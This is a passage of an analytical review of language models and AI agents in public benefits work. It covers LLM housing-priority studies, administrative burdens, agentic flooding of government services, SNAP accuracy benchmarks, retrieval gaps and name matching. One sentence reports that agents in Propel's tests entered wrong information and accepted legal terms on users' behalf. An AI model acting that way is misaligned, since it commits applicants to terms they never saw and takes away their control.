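Better data and more careful designers would prevent some of these failures, but no designer can foresee every case. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street-Level Algorithms* that officials can rethink what a rule means before they decide a new kind of case, while a trained algorithm applies the boundary between yes and no that it learned from past examples. Its developers can correct that boundary only afterwards, if they learn of the mistake and retrain the system.

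After mothers protested in 2008 about Facebook's removal of breastfeeding photos, the company made an exception to its ban on nudity. Moderators then had to decide whether the exception covered photos where the baby wasn't feeding or the child was much older. They debated the reasons for the exception and worked out what it should cover. An image classifier that processes such a photo for the first time sorts it according to its training, without considering those reasons, and sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

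Bovens and Zouridis note, however, that some front-line staff always applied the rules as mechanically as they could. Still, by this argument, benefit services face a particular danger, because developers can correct only the mistakes they hear about, and there is no refusal on record when someone is wrongly discouraged from applying.

### Can language models restore the flexibility?

Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote about systems that sort cases using a boundary fixed in training. A language model can instead read a person's explanation in ordinary words alongside the text of a rule, and work through how the rule applies before it answers. The care worker could write that she and her aunt share only a kitchen, even if no designer had created a field for that. A model might therefore restore some of the flexibility that forms removed, for far more people than an office can see in a day.

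This only works if the model's judgement is reasonably steady and follows the purpose of the programme. Flexibility is not enough, because an official who decided the same file differently each time would also be flexible. Accountability is also a problem. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their decision trees so that citizens could check how software interpreted the law, but a language model contains no such rules to publish.

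*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement on homelessness services in St. Louis, Missouri. In the first experiment, eight language models read ten pairs of household profiles and chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing (a scarce longer-term place with support) and which should get emergency shelter. The researchers asked about each pair ten times under each of four conditions, which varied whether the model saw or made predictions about the households. In an earlier study, 458 members of the public had judged the same pairs.

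With only the profiles, the models mostly gave the same answer each time a pair was repeated. But they chose the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, much as the untrained people had. With only predictions of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, they followed one principle more consistently. Seven of the eight tended to choose the lower-risk household, whereas official policy in homelessness services is to put the most vulnerable first.

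The second experiment used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, collected between 2021 and 2024. To keep the answers confidential, the researchers used two small models they could run on their own computers, one from Meta's Llama family and one from DeepSeek. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, or about 21,000 pairs for the single adults alone. An algorithm then turned the results into a full ranking, with the households the model judged most in need at the top. The researchers ran the process twice for each model.

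Two rankings by the same model often disagreed, with correlations ranging from 0.03 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The models' rankings were also only weakly related to those of the two official scoring systems in St. Louis, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22.

Among single adults, the main official score predicted who had received intensive housing help better than Llama or DeepSeek did. When one person who got help and one who didn't were chosen at random, the official score ranked the recipient higher about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 52% for DeepSeek. Guessing would give 50%. For families and young people, neither the models nor the official scores did much better than guessing.

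The official scores are an imperfect standard for judging the models, since critics have found them biased against some groups, and who gets housing depends partly on what is available that day. The disagreement between two runs of the same model is a clearer problem, because it does not depend on the accuracy of the scores. These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, though, and the larger models available in late 2026 are far more capable and may well be more consistent. The instructions also explained the two kinds of housing but did not tell the models to put the most vulnerable people first. The study is therefore better evidence of how models use their own judgement than of how they apply a written rule, such as SNAP's household test.

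Free text can introduce errors of its own. In Llama's first ranking of families, "couch-hopping" as a living arrangement had by far the largest influence of the answers the researchers list, while "couch-surfing" had a small influence in the opposite direction, even though both phrases mean sleeping in other people's homes. Perhaps only a few families wrote "couch-hopping", which would make the estimate unreliable, but a form with a single box for staying with friends or relatives would have treated the two answers alike.

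## Do AI agents reduce burdens or replace them with new ones?

Much of the work of claiming a benefit needs no judgement, such as finding the rules, filling in the form, collecting the documents and waiting on the phone. A model that ranks homeless families inconsistently might still do all of this well. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists ten such burdens under learning, compliance and psychological costs, and matches each to something an AI agent could do about it. The list doesn't measure how much work agents save or how much new work they create.

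Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people whose applications for SNAP had failed at least once. Each read a mock refusal letter and asked questions of a chatbot the researchers had built from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Indiana's policy manual. The chatbot could explain the rules but couldn't file or decide an application. The researchers found the participants through a Reddit forum, and nine of the ten had a degree, so the study probably missed people who struggle with computers and official language. Ten interviews can show that a burden exists, but not how common it is.

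### Learning the rules, and learning the agent

An agent could explain regulations in plain language, compare a person's details with the eligibility rules and watch for programmes the person has never heard of. The applicants in the interviews badly wanted explanations. One complained that caseworkers disagreed about whether money borrowed from a relative counts as income. Another found the chatbot's answer far more thorough than the two sentences in the refusal letter.

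But they also had to learn new things, especially what was safe to tell the chatbot. One participant regularly emailed sensitive details to caseworkers, yet would have phoned to ask before giving the chatbot a case number. Others wanted to know who would receive their data and what they would do with it. Some would have trusted a tool from a university or a food bank more than one from the government, while others looked for a government web address. A government address doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. New York City's own MyCity chatbot wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, according to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026).

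People also have to learn what to ask. If the care worker writes only that she lives with her son and her aunt, she has left out the kitchen arrangements that decide her case. A good agent would ask about them. If it doesn't, she can get a correct answer only if she already knows the rule she wanted it to explain.

### Filling in the form, and checking it

Agents could take over more of the compliance work. Schmitz and colleagues' list includes writing formal letters, filling in forms, navigating government websites, attaching documents and tracking deadlines. Help with deadlines alone could matter a great deal. When one of the San Francisco households missed a late interview, an agent could have asked for a new date at once.

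The main new burden is checking the answers. Some of the people Jo and colleagues interviewed said they would look up the chatbot's answers on an official website or call the SNAP office, which would put them back in the phone queue. Five of the ten interviewees accepted its answers without checking, even though the researchers had warned them it could be wrong.

Jo and colleagues attribute this difference to how much people trust the system's competence, its integrity and its good intentions towards them. People who trust its competence too little check everything and save little time, while those who trust it too much miss its mistakes. Participants suggested the chatbot should cite the regulation behind each answer. That would make checking quicker, but the researchers doubt it would persuade the most trusting users to check at all.

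Whether an agent saves time overall depends on how these costs add up. Let L be the time a task takes by hand, i the time needed to instruct the agent, c the time needed to check its work, p the chance that a serious mistake gets through, and R the time needed to repair one. On average, the agent saves time only if

i + c + pR < L.

Suppose a form takes three hours to fill out by hand, or 20 minutes to explain to an agent and 30 minutes to check, and that undoing a wrongful denial takes ten hours. The agent then saves time on average if its mistakes lead to wrongful denials in fewer than about 22% of applications. If an unusual household needs 90 minutes for checking, the threshold falls to about 12%. But if that household would also have needed an extra hour to fill out the form by hand, the threshold returns to 22%. These invented figures suggest that unusual circumstances weaken the case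 for an agent when they make mistakes more likely, or when they add more time to checking than to filling out the form by hand. A mistake could also leave a family without food benefits for a month, which this comparison of time doesn't include.

Companies that build agents expect users to keep checking the agents' work. Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* proposes that users review every answer that could affect their eligibility, and that an agent never accept legal terms unless the user has seen the full text. Propel reached this position after agents in its own tests entered wrong information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf.

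Propel's proposal draws on the roles human helpers already have. Assisters, such as SNAP outreach workers, explain programmes and prepare applications without taking on legal liability. Preparers, such as paid tax preparers, are liable for what they submit, and authorised representatives act fully in the applicant's place. Since an AI agent can't be liable under current US law, Propel would treat agents as assisters. This is a cautious choice, but it leaves the applicant responsible for mistakes she may not be able to recognise. Someone with an unusual household might gain more from a human preparer who is liable for the result.

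An earlier attempt shows that agencies can also end up having to fix problems. In 2015, Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, began faxing SNAP applications to states for its users and named itself as their authorised representative. It had not coordinated with the states, which received applications containing only special characters and symbols. The federal government had to issue emergency guidance, and Intuit shut the service down by 30 January. Propel says this left "countless families in the dark".

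### Feeling heard, and feeling watched

Schmitz and colleagues suggest that an agent could remember a person's whole case, so the person doesn't have to explain it again to each new official. It could also follow the case's progress, handle refusals and make follow-up calls. People whose circumstances take the most explaining could benefit most.

Some interviewees expected a chatbot to be easier to talk to than an official. "You can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care," one said. Another, who said a caseworker had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars, expected an AI system to be neutral.

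Others feared that AI would apply the rules more strictly and turn more people down. One valued going in person because officials there "give you an ear", whereas they would judge an online applicant by a set of parameters. Much of this worry was about AI making decisions, which the chatbot in the study didn't do. Jo and colleagues note that people's preferences for caseworkers or chatbots rested mostly on belief, because nobody had shown them how accurate either was.

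One interviewee had no lease to prove his housing costs, so his caseworker suggested another way to prove them. His account is the best argument for human help in these interviews. He needed an official who both knew what other proof would count and wanted him to succeed.

### The hopeful case

Software might be able to give the same advice to far more people. Propel's *Benefits navigation and the potential of AI* argues that the cost of finding rules, interpreting them and applying them to someone's situation is approaching zero. An agent could then have as much information about the rules as the official handling the case. Under federal SNAP rules, for example, an agency must help applicants who ask for help because they can't provide the proof it requests. The care worker could learn this as soon as she realised the lease was in her aunt's name.

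Propel uses the term "hidden paths" for options that exist but that agencies don't present by default. It discovered one while testing a tool that explained SNAP letters. The letter told people who had missed an interview to phone, but a legal aid expert pointed out that it left out the most useful advice, which was that they also had a right to ask for an interview in person. That could be much better if the phone lines were jammed. An agent could also make an appeal less frightening by explaining that a "fair hearing" can take place by phone, that the person can bring someone along, and that agencies often fix the problem before the hearing.

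Hidden paths probably matter most to people with unusual circumstances, since the default instructions suit them least. Agents could therefore help these people more than they help others, provided the agents find the right exception and don't invent one.

Webb makes the broader case for the British government's AI Studio. He cites an estimate that people in Britain spend 15 billion hours a year on administration in their personal lives, worth £200 billion. Even a small reduction would free a lot of time. He also hopes agents might make access to services more equal, but that depends on who can use them, and Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable agents cost money. Propel has a commercial interest because it is building such tools. Neither Propel nor Webb gives results showing that more people received a benefit.

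### When cheaper claims bring more claims

If agents do make claiming easier, more people will probably claim. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to a study that Schmitz and colleagues cite. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* also predicts that agents could raise demand enough to strain agencies.

Higher demand is good if it comes from people who were already entitled to help, but it can still overwhelm an office that planned for fewer applicants. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up rates. In the United States, Propel notes, states must now pay 75% of SNAP's administrative costs, up from 50%, so each extra application costs them more to process.

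Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and strains a government service. To look for examples, they had language models search 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to courts, and the models suggested 2,288 services. The researchers kept a case only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to submit, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other credible source attributed the change to AI. After a human reviewer checked the results, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions remained.

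Government officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Nine cases concerned benefits and social protection, and 19 concerned courts and legal services. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and half the cases showed both changes. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. People were challenging refusals more often because it had become easy, but there was no evidence that they were more likely to win.

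In 87% of cases, people were using language models to write text with little effort and then handling the rest of the process themselves. This may be partly because officials notice some uses of AI more easily than others. A rambling letter that cites invented laws looks AI-written, but a benefits form that an agent filled in may look exactly like one that a person filled in.

The 84 cases make it likely that AI is increasing demand for at least some services, because otherwise many separate officials would have to be wrong. They don't show how common these increases are, since the search collected only positive examples. They also don't show how much of any increase AI caused, since only 25 cases have figures for volume, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Demand can rise sharply for other reasons too. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection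 Bureau more than doubled in a year, to 6.6 million, and the bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*).

### How agencies respond

Agencies can restrict requests or increase their capacity to handle them. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments made requests harder to submit or took steps towards doing so. Australia, for example, considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on a consultation. Governments introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases and made small changes to the service's design in 13. Brazil used AI to look for fake medical certificates in disability benefit claims.

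Schmitz and colleagues expect restrictions to stop most surges, and agencies can introduce them much faster than they can redesign a service. Many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications, so benefit offices that want to reduce demand may instead require identity checks or in-person appointments, or limit how often someone can apply.

The researchers recommend that governments avoid a rush to such measures by working out now which services are most exposed, connecting those services to a digital identity system and clarifying which responses are legal. With a digital identity system, an agency could enforce limits automatically and fill in facts it already holds, leaving the applicant less to do.

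British organisations have proposed gentler measures. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates information rights, tells public bodies in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that using AI does not in itself make a request invalid. Staff should help people clarify confusing requests, and can refuse those that are excessively burdensome or intended only to disrupt. The ICO also offers wording that asks people to check AI-written requests for errors and unnecessary breadth, and Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* uses nearly the same text. This keeps the service open but gives people another thing to check.

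mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* warns that agencies may ration access without thinking about whom they exclude. The civic technology organisation suggests that they should reward clear and concise submissions, and be open about their criteria if they have to ration. It gives the example of the British Academy, which uses a partial lottery to choose among funding applications that score above a cutoff. That method can't decide who gets a benefit to which everyone eligible has a right. mySociety's preference for fixing shared problems once is more useful here. If an agency noticed that leases in relatives' names kept causing refusals, it could change what it accepts as proof for everyone.

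Loosemore (2026), in *The end to governing in prose*, wants governments to stop waiting for claims and, with people's consent, use the data they hold to offer people what they seem entitled to. People would only have to correct mistakes. Someone whose records are complete might not have to apply at all. But Loosemore accepts that such a system needs rules a machine can apply, and fears it will leave less room to weigh a person's particular circumstances. He also expects governments to limit appeals through fees or other hurdles, because AI will make appealing almost effortless.

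### Who would bear the new restrictions?

Administrative burdens often fall hardest on people who are already vulnerable. It is reasonable to infer that restrictions introduced in response to AI would also fall more heavily on people with unusual circumstances, but no study has measured whether they do.

Unusual cases tend to require more contact with the agency. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary claim takes three contacts and an unusual one takes eight, because of extra documents, questions and corrections, and that 5% of people give up at each contact. About 86% of ordinary applicants and 66% of unusual ones would finish. If new identity checks raised the share giving up at each contact to 10%, completion would fall by 13 percentage points to 73% for ordinary applicants, and by 23 points to 43% for unusual ones. This gap appears whenever a restriction applies to every contact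 and some people need many more contacts than others.

Limits on the number of applications would have a similar effect, since someone whose first attempt failed over a missing document would have fewer attempts left. A digital identity check would stop people whose records are wrong or incomplete before they could explain why. Short, structured forms are easier to process than long letters, but they leave the care worker no room to explain her kitchen. Even without a new rule, staff who have read hundreds of padded AI letters may start to skim long explanations, including those that complicated cases need.

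Some responses could help people with unusual circumstances. Jo and colleagues suggest that caseworkers would have more time for complex tasks if AI handled routine ones. An in-person interview may be the best chance for someone whose papers need explaining, but it is a burden for someone with a simple claim and no car. Requiring everyone to attend one would also lengthen the queue for the people who need it most, so an agency would do better to offer interviews on request and make sure people know they can ask.

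## How accurate are language models on unusual benefit cases?

An agent saves people work only if its answers are usually right. The most detailed public test of language models' answers about SNAP is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, developed it with the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America, two organisations that work on improving public services.

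### How the SNAP benchmark works

The benchmark has 459 scenarios covering all 50 states, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. Each scenario has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and background that comes out only if the conversation continues, such as the size of the bonus. Each question also has a rubric that lists what a reliable answer should contain, and SNAP policy experts checked these rubrics. They have 2,931 criteria, or about six per question, and a model's score is the percentage of criteria it meets.

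Vals AI bases its published scores on 230 randomly selected scenarios. In the June 2026 study, it tested each model on single answers and longer conversations, each with and without web search. GPT-5.5 plays the client, and Claude Opus 4.7 grades the answers against the rubric.

In one sample conversation, a simulated client in Missouri asks how long leftover benefits stay on a payment card after someone stops qualifying. According to the experts, Missouri removes the money 274 days after paying it in, even if the client is still using the card. According to the tested model's reply, federal rules let states choose between this method and one that counts from the last time the card was used. The model couldn't find which method Missouri had chosen, partly because the state's policy memos are behind a password. Its reply included this limitation and a recommendation to plan for the stricter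 method.

That answer met three of the five criteria, but anyone who followed it would still have spent the money in time. A failed criterion therefore isn't always a harmful mistake.

### How far to trust the scores

The June study has two versions. The averages in version 1 cover 13 models, and the averages in version 1.1, the current version, cover 12 of those 13.

| Condition | Version 1 | Version 1.1 |
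|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Single answer with web search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Conversation with web search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

Conversation and search help in both versions, but by different amounts. In version 1.1, conversation alone adds 24.5 percentage points and search alone adds 4.5. In version 1, each adds about 7. The newer averages leave out Claude Fable 5, but that doesn't explain the difference, because conversation adds only 7.6 points in version 1 for the other 12 models. In its descriptions of the two versions, Vals AI doesn't say what changed.

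Vals AI explains the benefit of conversation by comparing the models to caseworkers, who get better results when they ask good follow-up questions. The Missouri conversation doesn't fit that explanation well, because only the client asked questions. The client's notes read like a list of points that a good answer should make, including the correct answer for Missouri. The client asked which method the state used and how the state would send notice before removing the money.

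Few real clients would know to ask those things. If the notes for other scenarios are similar, the conversation scores overstate how much models help people who, like the care worker, may not know which facts matter.

By 12 October 2026, Vals AI had tested 50 models on version 1.1. With conversation and search, Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 74.90% and Wonder Full at 73.75%. Claude Fable 5, the best model in version 1 of the June study, scored 70.43% on version 1.1.

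Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points lower than Opus 5. In mid-November, Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* listed the same top three for the SNAP test. The newer Claude Fable 5.2, which led the company's general index at the time, had either not taken the SNAP test or not made the top three. Later that month, Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* still listed Opus 5 first.

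Good answers have also become cheap. In June, Vals AI worried that the people who most need help with SNAP would be the least able to afford the best models. In October, Opus 5 cost $3.95 per question, but MiMo V2.6 Pro scored 68.94% for 8 cents. Both took at least half an hour of computing time per question, too slow for a live chat. Kimi K3 took about seven minutes and scored 68.20%.

The grading adds uncertainty. To choose a judge, Vals AI had experts grade 124 criteria from 20 answers by one model, and the judge it chose agreed with them 80.6% of the time. This judge was stricter than the experts, failing 15 of the 82 criteria they passed (18%) and passing 7 of the 40 they failed (17.5%).

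These figures allow a rough correction. If t is the share of criteria that experts would pass, the judge should on average report

0.82t + 0.175(1 − t).

A perfect answer would therefore score only about 82%. Opus 5's 76.93% would correspond to roughly 92% by the experts' standards, and the June average of 58.4% to about 63%. This sample is too small to rely on, and the true figure for Opus 5 could easily be ten points lower. The judge may also make different mistakes on stronger models' answers. Still, the best models may be considerably better than their scores indicate.

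The scores can also make models look better than they are. In version 1, the best model met 71.7% of the criteria, but Vals AI described this in its summary as giving correct answers 71.7% of the time. If a model had a 77% chance of meeting each of six criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all six on 21% of questions. Failures probably cluster in the harder questions, so the actual share of complete answers should be higher. All criteria also count equally, so an answer can meet five out of six and still be wrong about whether the client qualifies. Vals AI hopes to separate high-stakes questions from minor ones in future.

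The benchmark has no scores for human caseworkers. Vals AI notes that people routinely wait more than an hour to reach state offices by phone, and one applicant whom Jo and colleagues interviewed complained that caseworkers contradicted each other. A model that meets 77% of the criteria might be worse than a good caseworker but better than the help many people can get.

### Why version 1 was labelled "saturated"

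Vals AI has archived version 1 with a notice that performance on it "has saturated", which usually means a benchmark has become too easy to be useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language model benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models. In slides on the same study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) adds that scores must also be approaching the highest level achievable. If scores cluster well below that level, the coalition calls it stagnation.

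Version 1 doesn't clearly meet either condition. The best model scored 71.7% and the next best 62.1%. The judge's strictness may put the highest achievable score nearer 82% than 100%, which would put 71.7% closer to the limit, but the test still separated the top two models by almost ten points. Vals AI gives no other reason for archiving it. The notice may be standard wording for a benchmark that a new version has replaced, and it isn't evidence that models have mastered SNAP.

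### Do models do worse on unusual cases?

Vals AI breaks its June results down by topic. In version 1.1, models met 58.4% of criteria overall, compared with 55.1% on household composition, 56% on verification and 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status. All three topics were also slightly below average in version 1. They are the topics closest to the problems faced by the care worker and by people with foreign documents or an uncommon legal status.

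The test had only 22 questions on household composition, ten on verification and six on citizenship. If scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the 95% margins of error would be about 8, 12 and 16 points. Scores on all three topics are within 7 points of the average, so the differences could easily be due to the choice of questions.

Models did better than average on other topics that involve less common circumstances, meeting 66.2% of criteria on student eligibility, 66.7% on moving between states and 64.5% on disability. They scored lowest on denials, at 41.2%, but there were only three questions on that topic.

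Even a large sample of topics would be only a rough guide to accuracy on unusual cases, because people with ordinary and unusual circumstances can ask about the same topics. A married couple with two children, whom the rules cover plainly, might ask about household composition, and someone with a very unusual family might ask how to replace a lost payment card. A topic can also be hard for everyone because its rules are complicated. The scenarios are deliberately weighted towards common problems, and Vals AI acknowledges that they underrepresent citizenship and immigration questions.

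The experts' explanations for the low scores are more useful than the topic averages because they describe what makes a case hard. Models did badly on questions that depended on how a local office works, such as how to reschedule a missed interview, and on questions where several rules interacted, such as those on household composition, income deductions and a state's own limits. People with unusual circumstances are more likely to fall under several rules at once, as the care worker does with the household and income rules.

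The experts' other explanation is that the law changed recently. The tax-and-spending law of July 2025 changed both the work requirements and the rules for immigrants, but models met 59.6% of criteria on work requirements and only 51.7% on citizenship and immigration status. Vals AI suspects that people discussed the new work rules more online, so the latest models' training data included more about them. If so, immigrants' cases would be atypical because the new rules for them are rare in the training data. This is a guess, though, because only six questions covered immigration status.

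Vals AI concludes that missing information, rather than model capability, is the main limit on accuracy, because states keep much of what the models need in internal manuals and local procedures. It recommends that states publish more, and that developers build chatbots that draw on official documents for a single state or stage of the process. The Missouri conversation supports this. But the best score on version 1.1 rose by more than six points between June and October, while the models still searched the public web, so better models can make up for some of the missing information.

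An average can hide a large gap between groups. If a tenth of cases are unusual, a model that meets 80% of the criteria on ordinary cases and 50% on unusual ones will score 77% overall, the same as a model that meets 77% on both. The SNAP benchmark can't distinguish these two models because nobody has labelled its scenarios by how unusual the client is.

### Two other tests of benefits advice

In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested language models on general government information in Britain. They collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's main website, and had a language model write questions and answers from them. After cleaning, 22,066 question-and-answer pairs remained, across 16 areas from benefits to business tax. Each question comes from an invented person with an age group, level of education, digital literacy, profession, income and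 region.

The researchers tested 11 models, some on 7,355 questions and others on a sample of 500. To score an answer, they split it into separate claims and checked these against the facts in the expected answer. Precision, P, is the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines them as

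2PR / (P + R).

When models answered once, without being shown examples, their mean scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1. Their median scores were higher, at 0.86 to 0.96, which means that most answers were good but a minority were very poor. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the time, so a poor answer will seldom come with a warning.

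Majithia and colleagues report scores by model rather than by type of person, so their results don't show whether the poor answers went to people with unusual circumstances. The invented people differ in ordinary ways, such as income or region, and each had to suit the gov.uk page behind the question, so the test could not include anyone whose situation no gov.uk page describes.

The scoring method can give a perfect score to an answer that leaves out an exemption the person needs. Suppose the expected answer contains eight facts, one of which is the exemption. If a model makes ten supported claims about the other seven facts and omits the exemption, its recall is ten divided by eight, which is capped at 1. Its precision is also 1 because all ten claims are supported, so the answer gets a perfect score.

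Ponak, in *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, describes a much smaller pilot with the organisation All Tech Is Human. Experts validated 30 SNAP questions, each with an answer sourced from federal regulations or official guidance. The models generally did well on questions about simple households and basic income limits. They did worse on recent changes, differences between federal and state rules, and what Ponak calls "layered edge cases". These included families whose members have different immigration statuses, refugees who had become permanent residents, and older people subject to two kinds of work rule with different age limits.

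This comes closer than the topic averages to comparing ordinary and unusual applicants, but Ponak gives no separate scores for the two kinds of question. The pilot also used small models that are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged about 40% without access to policy documents, which is weak evidence about the models available in late 2026. Newer models may still show the same pattern, since Vals AI's experts also found in June that combinations of rules caused errors.

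Many British benefits have one set of national rules and one official website, so the local variation that causes trouble in SNAP should matter less for them. But interacting rules are common in both Britain and the United States.

### Does the user's way of writing change the answer?

People also describe the same situation in different ways. The rules treat two people with the same facts alike, so a model should give them the same answer.

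*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether a model's answer to a question depends on the conversation before it. The study used 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people, along with information about each person's age, gender, ethnicity and background. The researchers added the same questions to the end of each conversation and measured how likely the model was to answer yes. Because the wording of the questions never changed, any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

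One set of questions covered 50 US government benefits. Each benefit appeared twice, once for someone who qualified and once for someone who didn't, and each question included the facts needed to decide. The two models tested were Llama3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion, both of which anyone can download. Women and non-binary people were less likely than men to get an answer of "eligible" from either model, although gender was irrelevant to the rules. Qwen3's answers about benefits varied much more with the user's identity than Llama3's.

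The gender effects were small. The differences Kearney and colleagues plot are within about 0.1 in log-odds. A shift of 0.1 turns a 50% chance of a yes into about 52.5%, but it moves a 95% chance by less than half a percentage point. Irrelevant cues therefore matter most when the chance is near 50%. If the chances are closer to 50% in unusual cases, how the user writes could affect those cases more, but Kearney and colleagues didn't test that.

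The researchers also counted the questions that showed a statistically significant difference between groups. This count can mislead, because with 100 questions and their 5% threshold, about five would show a significant difference by chance. With thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can also be significant.

The study has other limitations. The benefits question often followed an unrelated conversation about values or a controversial topic, and some people may have stated their gender outright instead of revealing it through style. The models had to answer yes or no and could not ask for more information. The researchers measured only whether answers were consistent, so a model could pass by giving everyone the same wrong answer. Still, the study shows that testing each question once, in one neutral form, can miss differences that matter to users.

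### When plain words don't find the rule

Wording can also cause problems before a model starts to write its answer. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which a search system picks relevant passages from a collection of documents and the language model answers from them. A chatbot based on a state's own manuals would probably work this way. If the wording leads the search to miss the right passage, the model has to answer without the rule.

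Sapru (2026), in *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap*, tested the search step. The study used 51 passages, each stating one federal rule on benefits such as SNAP, Medicaid, housing or tax credits. Sapru wrote 25 questions in two forms, one in official language and one in everyday words. For example, the everyday version of a question about crisis help from the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program came from someone whose "heat is about to get shut off". Both forms had the same correct passage, so only the language differed.

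A standard search method called BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. It put a correct passage in its top five results for all 25 questions in official wording, but for only 11 (44%) of the same questions in plain wording. It ranked a correct passage first for 84% of the official versions and 16% of the plain ones. Two other methods also did much worse with plain wording.

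The cause was a difference in vocabulary. Sapru found that the official questions shared, on average, 63% of their content words with the correct passage, while the plain ones shared only 11%. People write "food stamps" or "daycare", but the rules use "Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program" and "Child Care and Development Fund", and a system that matches words can't connect these terms.

Sapru then added a list that translated everyday terms into official ones before the search, which raised BM25's success on plain questions from 44% to 80%. Such a list is easier for an agency or legal aid group to inspect and update than a model that rewrites questions. But the list and the plain questions came from the same process, so Sapru treats 80% as the most that such a list could achieve. A list made for one group of people would probably help less with another group's questions.

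The study is a useful warning about older search methods, but it doesn't show that current chatbots fail as often, because all three methods it tested rely on matching words. Many newer systems compare passages by meaning, which should help with this problem, and Sapru names testing them as the most important open question. An AI agent can also write its own searches, and a capable model can search for "SNAP" when someone asks about food stamps. In Vals AI's June study, models with both conversation and search averaged 13 to 58 web searches per question, so they had many chances to try different terms. But more searching did not guarantee better answers. The model that searched most scored 56.6%, while the best of the 12 scored 68.1% with about 19 searches per question.

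Many of the questions that failed in plain language were ordinary ones, such as whether a student can get food assistance, so the vocabulary gap is not mainly a problem of unusual circumstances. But a word list is likely to help people with unusual circumstances less, because it covers only the phrases its makers thought of. "Food stamps" is easy to translate, but if the care worker wrote "we share a kitchen but I do my own shopping", the system would have to connect that to SNAP's household rule, which is worded quite differently.

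The SNAP benchmark doesn't fill this gap. Its simulated client in Missouri wrote in tidy bullet points and asked about "the inactivity method", a phrase few people would use about a payment card. Majithia and colleagues took more care, basing the style of their questions on posts from forums such as Reddit. Neither test included the same question in both official and everyday language, so neither can show how much a person's wording affects the accuracy of the answers.

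### Has anyone compared typical and atypical applicants?

No published study appears to have tested language models on matched benefit cases that differ only in how unusual the applicant is. More broadly, *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, checking for realistic tasks, relevance to public services, and measures of cost and fairness. No benchmark met all of its criteria. The review came out in January, before Vals AI published its SNAP results.

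*Confidently Wrong* (2026) is the closest study to a direct comparison. It tested eight language models on decisions under British law, including two requirements for naturalisation (becoming a citizen). The models received the relevant legislation and an applicant's details, and had to decide whether the applicant was eligible. The study found a pattern of failure on scenarios with chains of exceptions. SNAP also has such chains, such as the separate-household exception for disabled people aged 60 or over, which has its own income limit.

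The researchers informally tried two or three versions of the instructions, such as telling models to consider every exemption before deciding, to check that the wording wasn't causing the failures. The models had the legislation in their prompts, so better access to the law would not have fixed these mistakes. Publishing more official documents, as Vals AI recommends, may therefore not be enough for complicated cases.

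*Confidently Wrong* compares the models with a program whose developers have already translated the rules into formal logic. This gives the program an advantage, because much of the difficulty in an unusual case lies in interpreting the law. A chain of exceptions is also a feature of the rules, so some people who depend on one have common circumstances. Someone with an unusual circumstance, such as having only one name, may face a very simple rule.

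## What happens when names and documents do not match?

SNAP's rules are the same for people who have only one name, but the agency still has to match them to wage records, identity documents and earlier applications. If its software fails to match these records, the applicant may have to prove that they belong to the same person and may go without benefits in the meantime. The opposite error, combining two people's records, can count a stranger's wages as the applicant's income.

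### How a valid name fails

People with one name sometimes get past a required surname field by repeating the name or typing a placeholder, so two agencies can end up with different versions. María García López has two surnames, but one office may file her under García while another takes García for a middle name and files her under López. People who change their names when they marry, divorce or transition still have old documents that show the former name. Fields that reject apostrophes, hyphens or accents can turn O'Brien into OBrien in one database and O Brien in another.

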